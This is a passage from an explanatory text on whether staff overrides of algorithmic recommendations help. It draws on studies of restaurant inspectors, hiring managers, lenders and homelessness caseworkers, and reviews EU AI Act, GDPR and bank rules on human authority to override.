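An employer usually can't rerun a decision the way engineers can when they test collision-avoidance systems in simulations, so it rarely learns whether its staff's overrides help. A few employers have let researchers compare decisions made with more and less discretion. Restaurant inspectors and hiring managers who departed from the algorithm's advice mostly got worse results. Lenders who did so got better results, but only with some borrowers.

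### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

In 2016, a city's inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but had time for only about 40% of them. That February and March, their department tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to visit. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the trial. The paper does not name the city, but the department's title and the public contest that produced one of the algorithms suggest it was Boston.

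The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The sophisticated one also used reviews and other data from Yelp. Each inspector first ranked restaurants in their own area in the order they planned to visit them. The department then shuffled the inspector's top choices and those of both algorithms into one list and asked the inspector to work down it. It told inspectors that it had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms.

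The department gives each violation 1, 2 or 5 points depending on how serious it is. Poor refrigeration, for example, scores 5.

| Who ranked the restaurant in their top 20 | Restaurants | Share visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Sophisticated algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one of them | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

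The algorithms' choices had about five more points than the inspectors' own, equivalent to one more violation of the most serious kind. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, and almost every inspector favoured their own. The Yelp data added little, although the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two algorithms.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the overrides lost, if we assume that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as bad as the visited ones in the same row. The average visit found 9.2 points. If inspectors had worked down the shuffled list, they would have averaged 10.3, so their overrides lost about a tenth of the possible total. If they had visited only restaurants that at least one algorithm ranked highly, they would have averaged 13.0. By this estimate, most of the shortfall from 13.0 came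 from the list itself, because the department had filled over 40% of it with restaurants that only the inspectors had chosen. Glaeser and colleagues instead blame the inspectors' discretion for losing much of the algorithms' benefit.

Inspectors most often said they departed from the list because it didn't account for distance. But the researchers found that inspectors had often skipped a recommended restaurant that was closer than the one they visited next. Inspectors also did no better at reaching overdue restaurants, popular ones or those with the most serious violations. In the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to pursue other objectives, without improving outcomes.

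The inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb. They were suspicious of older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants. The restaurants that only they ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for the sophisticated algorithm's choices and 3.2 years for the simple one's. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

Inspectors managed only 361 of the 1,042 visits on their lists, so skipping a restaurant was not always a rejection. Nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. The algorithms also learned from past inspections, so they may have sent inspectors back to places that a strict inspector had once visited. These limitations do not explain why inspectors so consistently preferred their own choices.

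The city later dropped the data and went back to its old system. The researchers also interviewed 29 inspection departments, all of which let inspectors decide where to go. One manager said restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention around the start of the season, which an algorithm might not account for. Two departments said discretion protected inspectors from burnout, a benefit that a count of violations would not measure. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of 36 inspectors never used them.

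### Managers who hired against a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who left had stayed 99 days or less, although the firms spent weeks training them. The firms phased in an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired with the test's help stayed about 25% longer.

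The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red one and left a green or yellow one unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

exception rate = [Y hired × G unhired + R hired × (G unhired + Y unhired)] / maximum possible.

Suppose four green, four yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager has passed over two greens for the yellow, which counts as two exceptions. The worst choice, two reds and a yellow, would have produced 18 exceptions, so the exception rate is 2/18, or 11%. The average in the study was 22%.

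Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired worse workers, who stayed 6–7% less time for each standard deviation increase in the manager's exception rate. In locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, more than half of the test's benefit disappeared. If managers made exceptions only when an interview revealed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

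Managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired them in a later month, which allows a more direct comparison. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12–14% longer than that red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but this estimate is imprecise.

In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers. These data therefore do not support the explanation that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

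Hoffman and colleagues' model shows how a manager can know something useful and still hire badly. The manager values a hire at

U = (1 − k)a + kb,

where *a* is what the worker is worth to the firm, *b* is something the firm does not care about and *k* is the weight the manager gives it. Take a green applicant who would stay 120 days and a yellow one who would stay 108. The manager knows this but shares a hobby with the yellow applicant, worth 40 on the same scale, and *k* is 0.3. The green applicant scores 0.7 × 120 = 84 and the yellow 0.7 × 108 + 0.3 × 40 = 87.6. The manager hires the yellow applicant and the firm loses 12 days' work.

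In the model, both bias and good information lead managers to make more exceptions, so a firm can't judge a manager by the exception rate alone and has to look at how the hires turn out. Even then, it can't tell favouritism from overconfidence, because the bias term, *b*, may stand for either. The difference matters because an overconfident manager might learn from feedback, while one who favours friends probably would not.

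The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made exceptions. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to have run out of green applicants. But nobody assigned discretion at random, and a link between frequent exceptions and worse hires doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Alex Frankel, who showed that under some conditions a firm does best to cap the number of exceptions.

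### Lenders who could adjust a credit limit

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomised lenders' discretion. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. For each customer, the credit-information company Credit2B supplied a neural-network risk score and a recommended credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, so it could hardly investigate each one.

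At the end of November 2018, half of the lenders got an on-screen slider, set to the recommended limit, that they could move up or down. Many lenders could already override the recommendation, but some needed a senior manager's approval. They also had to file the Credit2B report to justify each loan, and moving the slider changed the limit shown in that report. The slider therefore mainly made overrides easier.

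Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total, but they moved credit from some customers to others. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more for them than for lenders without it. The improvement came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, these lenders did no better than the others.

The pattern suggests that lenders helped where they had information that was unavailable to the model. They had written notes more often about the customers whose limits they changed most.

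Discretion made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The model was built only to predict late payment, but lenders may have deliberately taken more risk because generous credit can help a supplier win a sale. Orders did rise much more for lenders with the slider, but the order data cover each lender as a whole, so they can't show whether the risky customers placed the extra orders. If those customers did, the lenders gave up some safety for revenue, which their employers may well have wanted.

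Two months is a short time to judge credit, since a customer may pay at first and fail later. Credit2B did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred it from the loans. They had not registered their customer groups in advance, but the groups followed earlier theory, and a machine-learning check picked out similar ones. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### When discretion adds something

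These workplaces differed partly because some staff had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Suppliers deal with their customers regularly, while the neural network had little data on customers with neither public accounts nor an online presence. The inspectors had experience too, but most of what was useful in it was already in the record of past violations. As algorithms gain access to more data, staff will have less to add. Costello and colleagues' result for customers on social media suggests that this had already begun in 2018.

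People don't always help with cases that are hard for an algorithm. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a large American car-loan company. Loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans approved by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the staff did much worse on risky and complicated ones. A complicated application may contain plenty of data that a person struggles to weigh, whereas there is too little data about a supplier's obscure customer, and a phone call can supply some. The experiments also differ in design, because the car-loan company compared an algorithm with its human process, while Costello and colleagues compared two groups that both had an algorithm's advice.

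Decision-makers' own goals can cancel out the benefit of what they know. In the car-loan experiment, the gap between staff and algorithm was wider near approval cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the company's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also found that loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender added less profit to the AI's recommendations where their interests diverged from the company's. They added more when they used more "soft" information, such as a borrower's family support or an explanation of a lawsuit. Officers at the company decided alone until 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back to decide with the AI's advice, according to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*.

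Feedback probably also matters. Suppliers see every month which customers have paid. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so others had to deal with a bad exception. Inspectors learned what was wrong at the restaurants they visited but nothing about the ones they skipped. Bail judges get similarly one-sided feedback, and most of them also did worse than the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues. But none of these studies varied only the feedback, so its effect is a reasonable guess.

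College advisers have unusually good access to private information because they talk to students at length. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 students got intensive advising and 517 got standard advising. In the intensive group, software flagged students at risk, and advisers decided what to do, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher in the intensive group.

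Over four years, five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 interventions. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether students who looked the same in the university's data had different results depending on the adviser's choice of intervention. Five interventions passed this test for at least one outcome. On that basis, the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers also noted money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that were missing from the data, which supports this estimate.

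Passing this test doesn't prove expertise, as the researchers acknowledge, because an intervention that helped everyone equally would pass even if advisers handed it out at random. The researchers also had no record of the software's past risk ratings. The trial randomised the whole advising programme, so it can't show how much of the rise in graduation came from the advisers' discretion. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 participating institutions where the programme had a significant benefit.

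An employer can also influence whether staff look for private information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents a theoretical model in which an employer is more likely to give a person the final decision if it wants that person to put effort into learning about a case. The employer may even choose a less reliable AI, because people have little reason to investigate if the AI will make the decision. An employer that measures only current accuracy could therefore take away discretion and later find that staff no longer phone customers to learn more.

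Encouraging staff to question the algorithm may also help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by information systems professor Tian Lu, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The leaders in Allegheny County, by contrast, worried that their staff agreed with the tool too rarely.

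### Slight adjustments and the willingness to use an algorithm

An override right may also be worth having because people are more willing to use an algorithm they can change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use all of its predictions or none. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20 with their own.

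People who could make changes were much more likely to choose the model, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much. A third experiment found that, after receiving feedback, people whose adjustments were limited predicted better than those who could adjust without limits.

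*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. When participants could adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Charts that showed how the model worked had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Employers who want staff to accept an algorithm may therefore do better to let them adjust its predictions than to explain how it works, though they can do both.

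Both experiments used online or laboratory tasks with small bonuses, and participants could refuse the model altogether. The evidence from workplaces is less direct. Boston's inspectors could change as much as they liked, and they still ignored most of the algorithms' choices. Unlike the inspectors' shuffled list, the lenders' slider started from the algorithm's answer, and nearly all the lenders who got the slider seem to have used it. But they were already paying for the credit scores, so we can't tell from this whether control would persuade people who refuse to use an algorithm at all.

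Limiting the size of adjustments also limits the harm, because people who can move a prediction by only 10 percentiles can't make it more than 10 percentiles worse. This works for credit limits, prices and lengths of stay, where a decision can be slightly higher or lower. But an inspector either visits a restaurant or doesn't, so every override completely replaces the algorithm's choice. The employer can then limit only how often inspectors override.

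## Homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis and a limited number of overrides

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides, and compare the answer with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri. Caseworkers there mainly chose between emergency shelters and transitional housing, which offers more support but is scarcer. The mathematics is more convincing than the link to St. Louis, because no algorithm made recommendations there and there is no record of a fixed number of overrides.

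### Using an override now or saving it

Suppose two households need transitional housing and only one place is free. The model's default gives the place to the worse-off household. If that household would gain 10 units of welfare from it and the other would gain 14, overriding the default adds 4 to the total. If the worse-off household would gain more, overriding adds nothing.

Someone who thinks the neediest should always come first would not call this override an improvement. But homelessness agencies have to consider both need and results, because federal guidelines often call for putting vulnerable households first, while funders judge agencies by how many households get out of homelessness.

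In the model, a caseworker makes *T* decisions and may override *K* of them. At each decision, the caseworker sees the gain from overriding, *G*, and either uses an override or keeps it. Let *W*(*t*, *k*) be the total gain the caseworker can expect with *t* decisions and *k* overrides left. Then

W(t, k) = E[max{W(t − 1, k), G + W(t − 1, k − 1)}],

where E means the average over the possible gains, and *W* is zero when no decisions or no overrides are left. A caseworker who follows the default keeps all *k* overrides for later. One who overrides gains *G* today and has one override fewer. The caseworker should therefore override when today's gain is at least the value of keeping the override:

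G ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1).

The smallest interesting case has two decisions and one override. Suppose the default is right half the time, and otherwise overriding gains 4 or 16 with equal chance. A caseworker who still has the override at the second decision will use it for any gain, because there is nothing left to save it for. Keeping it is therefore worth

½ × 0 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 16 = 5.

At the first decision, the caseworker should skip a gain of 4 and take a gain of 16. The expected total is

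¼ × 16 + ¾ × 5 = 7.75.

A caseworker who overrides at the first chance to gain anything expects slightly less, ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.

With three decisions, the same calculation gives these thresholds:

| Decisions left | One override left | Two overrides left | Three overrides left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A caseworker with three decisions left should pass up a gain of 4 if they have only one override, but take it if they have two. The minimum gain that justifies an override also falls as fewer decisions remain, because an unused override has no value at the end.

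### Why the spread of gains matters and their size does not

If every gain in the two-decision example were ten times larger, the caseworker would face gains of 40 and 160 and a threshold of 50. The choices would be the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call behavioural invariance. They write each household's benefit from the place as

I = a + sX,

where *X* is a random draw from some distribution, *s* stretches all the benefits and *a* adds the same amount to each. The gain from an override is the difference between two households' benefits, so *a* cancels out and *s* multiplies what remains. At the last decision, the value of an override is the average gain, which also grows by a factor of *s*. Each earlier value is an average of the larger of two quantities that have both grown by that factor. Working backwards, every threshold grows exactly as much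 as the gains do, and the chance that a gain reaches the threshold never changes.

The theorem is useful because welfare has no natural unit, and the predicted override rate doesn't depend on which unit is used. However, it requires that an override carries no fixed burden. If the paperwork for each override were as bad as losing 5 units of welfare, a gain of 4 would never justify it and a gain of 40 usually would, so raising the stakes would change what the caseworker did.

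The spread of the gains affects the override rate. In each row of this made-up example, the default is wrong half the time, the average gain when it is wrong is 10, and the threshold at the first decision is 5.

| Gain when the default is wrong | Chance of overriding at the first decision | Chance of overriding at the second decision | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 11, equally likely | 50% | 25% | 7.50 |
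| 4 or 16, equally likely | 25% | 38% | 7.75 |
| 4 (95% of the time) or 124 (5%) | 2.5% | 49% | 7.98 |

Waiting to use an override is pointless when the gains are all similar, because the next case will be no better. But if the gains are fat-tailed, meaning that a few exceptional cases provide most of the benefit, the caseworker should save the override for one of those cases, such as a household in danger of violence.

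Pokharel and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern with smoother distributions. When benefits followed an exponential distribution, the chance of overriding at the first of two decisions was 30%, and it stayed at 30% when they made the benefits 100 times larger. With a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail, the chance fell from 32% to 20% as they increased the spread.

### Reconstructing the caseworkers' routine

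The St. Louis records cover 2008 to 2014, before federal policy made local services rank households by a vulnerability score. Caseworkers had no written formula, so the researchers used a default inferred from what caseworkers usually did. It came from *Discretionary Trees*, an earlier paper by Pokharel, Das and Fowler that used 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and earlier calls to the homelessness hotline.

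A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers allowed at most four questions in a row, on the theory that busy officials use simple rules for routine cases. One tree assigned transitional housing to women under 19, and to men who earned no more than $666.50 a month and either were under 23 or had called the hotline before. The researchers counted every placement that differed from the trees' prediction as a use of discretion.

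In the earlier paper, 3,065 of 12,546 placements (24%) differed from the trees' predictions. They included 688 upgrades, where the trees predicted a shelter and the household got transitional housing, and 749 downgrades, where the reverse happened. Both groups were less vulnerable than other households with the same prediction. The researchers estimated that transitional housing reduced the upgraded households' chance of becoming homeless again by more than it would have for a random group. They also estimated that the downgraded households did not lose significantly more from being placed in a shelter than a random group would have.

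This suggests that the caseworkers chose well, though both the benefits and the vulnerability scores are reconstructions. The result also resembles the model, in which an override goes to a less needy household that would benefit more. But the St. Louis default was a summary of habits rather than a rule to help the neediest first, and it favoured low-earning young men, who are not obviously the neediest.

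Some of the "overrides" may be parts of the routine that were too complicated for a short tree to capture. A more flexible model predicted the placements far better, so many departures from the tree followed a consistent pattern. With that model as the default, the override rate for shelters and transitional housing was 18.8%, compared with 21.3% for the original trees. Nobody recorded the actual routine, so it is impossible to tell how many overrides are errors in the trees.

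### Vacancies, Mondays and October

A household that leaves a shelter or transitional housing frees a place, so Pokharel and colleagues used departures in the previous week as a measure of vacancies. The table shows how the odds of an override changed with an increase of one standard deviation in departures.

| | 5.7 more departures from shelters | 4.4 more departures from transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
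| Odds of an upgrade | 16% lower | 10% higher |
| Odds of a downgrade | 16% higher | 19% lower |

Caseworkers therefore tended to override towards whichever service had room, although the 10% rise could be due to chance. Under the model, this would reflect a lower threshold for upgrades when places are plentiful. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers can't put anyone in transitional housing that is full. The resulting shelter placement would appear in the records as a downgrade, even if the caseworker had no choice.

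If the caseworkers had a limit, it was also on housing places rather than on overrides. Upgrades made up only 26% of entries to transitional housing, so other placements used most of the places. In the model, by contrast, only overrides use up the allowance.

Overrides were most common on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. If caseworkers overrode the routine in 21% of cases on an ordinary day, they would override it in about 25% on a Monday. At weekends the odds were 24% lower. October, the first month of the federal fiscal year, had the highest rate of any month. The odds were 30% lower in November and 41% lower in December.

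Pokharel and colleagues note that their theory associates early use of overrides with gains that are all fairly similar. But the theory fits this pattern only loosely. In their own simulation with 20 decisions and five overrides, gains with a thin tail led to overrides being spread nearly evenly rather than concentrated at the start. A dwindling yearly allowance also wouldn't explain why overrides recovered after December, with the odds of an override in February only 7% below October's.

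Staffing could explain the timing even if caseworkers were not rationing a limited number of overrides. Fewer people work at weekends, and they may leave difficult cases until Monday. Having more cases on Monday would not by itself raise the share of overrides, but having a higher proportion of difficult cases could. It could also make the trees err more often, which would look like more discretion. New budgets and reporting cycles might have a similar effect in October.

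The researchers found no sign that overrides became more sensitive to the remaining supply of transitional housing as the fiscal year went on. In February 2026 they wrote that the St. Louis patterns "validate the model's central mechanism". In the current version, they rightly call the vacancy result a consistency check and say that the data cannot distinguish budgeting from the other explanations for the timing.

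### Whether an organisation should cap overrides

The model covers how caseworkers can best use a limited number of overrides, but it doesn't justify the limit. In the model, caseworkers know exactly what each override would gain and never make a bad one, so a cap can only reduce the benefit of overrides. In the two-decision example, a caseworker's expected gain is 10 with two overrides and 7.75 with one.

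A cap may help when staff make mistakes, as many of the hiring managers and bail judges did. Suppose the caseworker still sees gains of 4 and 16, but overrides that seem to gain 4 actually lose 6. Without a cap, the caseworker makes both kinds, and the true expected total is

2 × (¼ × 16 − ¼ × 6) = 5.

With only one override, the caseworker does not waste it on an apparent gain of 4 at the first decision. The total rises to

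¼ × 16 + ¾ × 2.5 ≈ 5.9.

The cap prevents some of the overrides the caseworker was least enthusiastic about. In this example, that helps only if those overrides lose more than 3.2 on average. If they achieve nothing, the cap does more harm than good, because it sometimes blocks a gain of 16.

A cap also means that two identical households may get different treatment. In the example, a household for which an override would gain 4 does not get one at the first decision but may get one at the second. This would be hard to justify to the first household. Applicants might learn to come at the end of the month, when staff have overrides to use up.

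An algorithm's mistakes can also come in batches, but the model assumes that each case is independent of the last. During the fault in Allegheny County's tool, staff with a monthly allowance of overrides could have used them all on the first few dozen wrong scores and then had to follow the rest.

An organisation that wants to protect a scarce resource can limit the resource itself, as a fixed number of housing places already does. To prevent careless overrides, it can require a short written reason, which may discourage the weakest ones without blocking a strong one late in the month, though it may also deter some sound ones. A limit can still be useful as a trigger for review. Once someone passes a set number of overrides, a supervisor could look at a sample of them, while the person remains free to make more.

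### Limits that nobody has written down

Staff can face a limit on overrides even when the rules set none. A supervisor who accepts two overrides in a week may question a fifth. Allegheny's screeners had no quota, but *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports pressure on them that could have a similar effect. Workers who think too many disagreements will count against them have a reason to save their objections for the worst cases.

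An unwritten limit is harder to manage than a written one because the caseworker has to guess *K* and when the count resets. A caseworker who believes that only one override is safe will stop at one, even if the supervisor would have accepted two. In the two-decision example, that misunderstanding leads to a loss of 2.25. Cautious and new employees would probably guess lowest, so similar clients could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

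With a written cap, staff at least know that overrides up to that number are acceptable. Poland's job-centre advisers had no numerical limit but rarely changed a category. They might have done so more often with an explicit allowance of five in 100, if managers had honoured it. People can also challenge a written number, and the organisation can compare it with how often the algorithm turns out to be wrong.

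An unwritten limit is more flexible, since a sensible supervisor will ignore it in an emergency. A written cap needs an explicit exception for emergencies, and staff may treat the number as a target and use up whatever is left. The naviHealth target had some of the drawbacks of both, because it was a precise number but staff had to work out for themselves what would happen if they exceeded it.

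## Laws requiring a person with authority to reject the output

In most of the workplaces described so far, the employer decided how freely staff could reject the algorithm's output. The European Union's AI Act limits that choice. It requires organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk to give someone the authority to override them. These include many systems for hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and the courts, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The EU planned to apply this requirement from August 2026 but has postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

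### What the AI Act requires of makers and users

The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Article 14* of the Act, reproduced online by the European Commission, requires the design to let overseers understand the system's limits, spot faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and stop the system safely. The design must also let them decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

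The provider can build such measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells a sepsis alert might add a button for dismissing it and instruct hospitals to keep a senior doctor on call for disputed cases.

The deployer chooses the overseers, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer that breaks its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals.

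On paper, these two articles largely cover the four things an operator needs. Article 14 deals with the technical means and much of the information, and Article 26 with permission ("authority") and perhaps backing ("support"). But neither article defines support. A manager who defends an employee after a bad override provides it, but an IT help desk arguably does too. Dennstädt and colleagues read Article 26 mainly as a reason to train staff, because clinicians can't override a system well without knowing its limits. Training would not have helped the California nurse Melissa Beebe, who knew enough to doubt a sepsis alert but expected discipline if she was wrong.

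### What the two articles leave open

The Act does not specify which employee must have the authority to override. In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that overseers can be the employees who use the system or people from outside the organisation. A hospital could therefore name one senior doctor as the overseer of its sepsis alerts and give no override right to the nurses who receive them.

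The deployer also controls how difficult overriding is, because Article 26 leaves it free to organise its staff and resources. Neither article explicitly prohibits requiring a long form or a supervisor's approval for an override, or setting a target like naviHealth's. A regulator could object that an employee who has to ask permission lacks "authority", but the deployer could reply that the supervisor is the overseer.

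Neither article protects an overseer from dismissal or discipline. Another part of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, so an employee who reported an unlawful ban on overrides would have some protection. An employee who overrode the system and turned out to be wrong would have to rely on ordinary employment law. California's vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have covered that situation more directly.

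It is unclear whether a one-way override satisfies Article 14. Spain's VioGén assesses someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, and the Act classes any AI that police use for this purpose as high-risk. An officer who can only raise a score can't "reverse" one that is too high. But overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Spain could argue that a raise-only rule is appropriate where missing a danger may be fatal. It might also argue that VioGén is not AI under the Act's definition because it adds up fixed weights.

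A general right to override would be dangerous in a cockpit when the crews of two aircraft must follow matching commands. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by leaving aircraft mostly to aviation law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The Commission can therefore keep the override right narrow where crews must coordinate.

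The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the default is inaction. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but they are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

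### When the duties apply

The amending regulation of July 2026 sets these dates for Articles 14 and 26.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
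| Intended for public authorities, even if already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that installs hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to appoint an overseer.

The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Many deployers were not ready either. In an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act.

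The extra time could help clarify what "authority" and "support" mean. The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26.

### A directive that protects overseers

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, does protect people who override an algorithm. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use algorithms to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Member states must make these companies employ enough people to oversee the automated decisions, with the authority to override them. These overseers must have protection from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing this job. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

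The directive's protection for overseers lacks the word "solely", which would have weakened AB 2575. But an overseer may still struggle to prove why the company dismissed them. If a courier or driver presents evidence that the company dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the company generally has to prove that it had another reason. That provision covers people who work through the platform and does not mention the staff who oversee its algorithms.

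All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed three countries with the required laws, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Overseers in most of the EU therefore can't yet rely on national laws implementing this protection.

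A country could extend similar protection to overseers in hospitals or banks, because the amended AI Act allows national laws that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

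An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. Europe's data protection authorities warn in their guidance that a token sign-off is not enough, and that the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA declined to give the applicant details of how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

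The court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender generally could not explain it.

Since this judgment, a formal override right is not enough to keep a score outside Article 22. Whether the article applies depends on how strongly the people who receive the score draw on it. A court applying the same reasoning might well conclude that Poland's job-centre advisers, who almost never changed the computer's category, drew strongly on it. But the Court of Justice did not define "strongly", and a low override rate alone can't settle the question. What staff do when the score is wrong, as in Allegheny County, would be better evidence.

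The judgment helps the loan applicant more than the lender's employee. It does not require the lender to let a loan officer ignore the score.

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, gives similar advice but stresses that it is not interpreting the law. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on each suspect but frequently followed the rating.

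California's privacy agency defined human involvement more precisely in rules it adopted in 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, from January 2027, the business must tell people about the technology and usually let them opt out. In many cases, instead of offering an opt-out, it can let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

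A business can check its procedures against California's three requirements more easily than it can guess what "draws strongly" means. But the Californian test is easier to pass without changing much. A business would pass if its recruiter reviewed every application and had the authority to reject the software's ranking, even if the recruiter had never rejected one. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a court might decide that the same recruiter draws strongly on the ranking. Neither test depends on whether the recruiter would get into trouble for rejecting it.

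### Bank rules on overriding a credit rating

EU bank-capital law regulates overrides in much more detail, partly because banks can gain from them. Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers, and the ratings help determine how much capital the banks must hold against losses. Staff can therefore reduce that amount by overriding a rating to make a borrower look safer.

Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves the overrides. They must record each override and who was responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including for each person responsible. The European Banking Authority's guidelines also expect banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and to act if staff exceed it. A high rate may mean that the model leaves out something important,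 in which case the bank should fix the model instead of restraining its staff.

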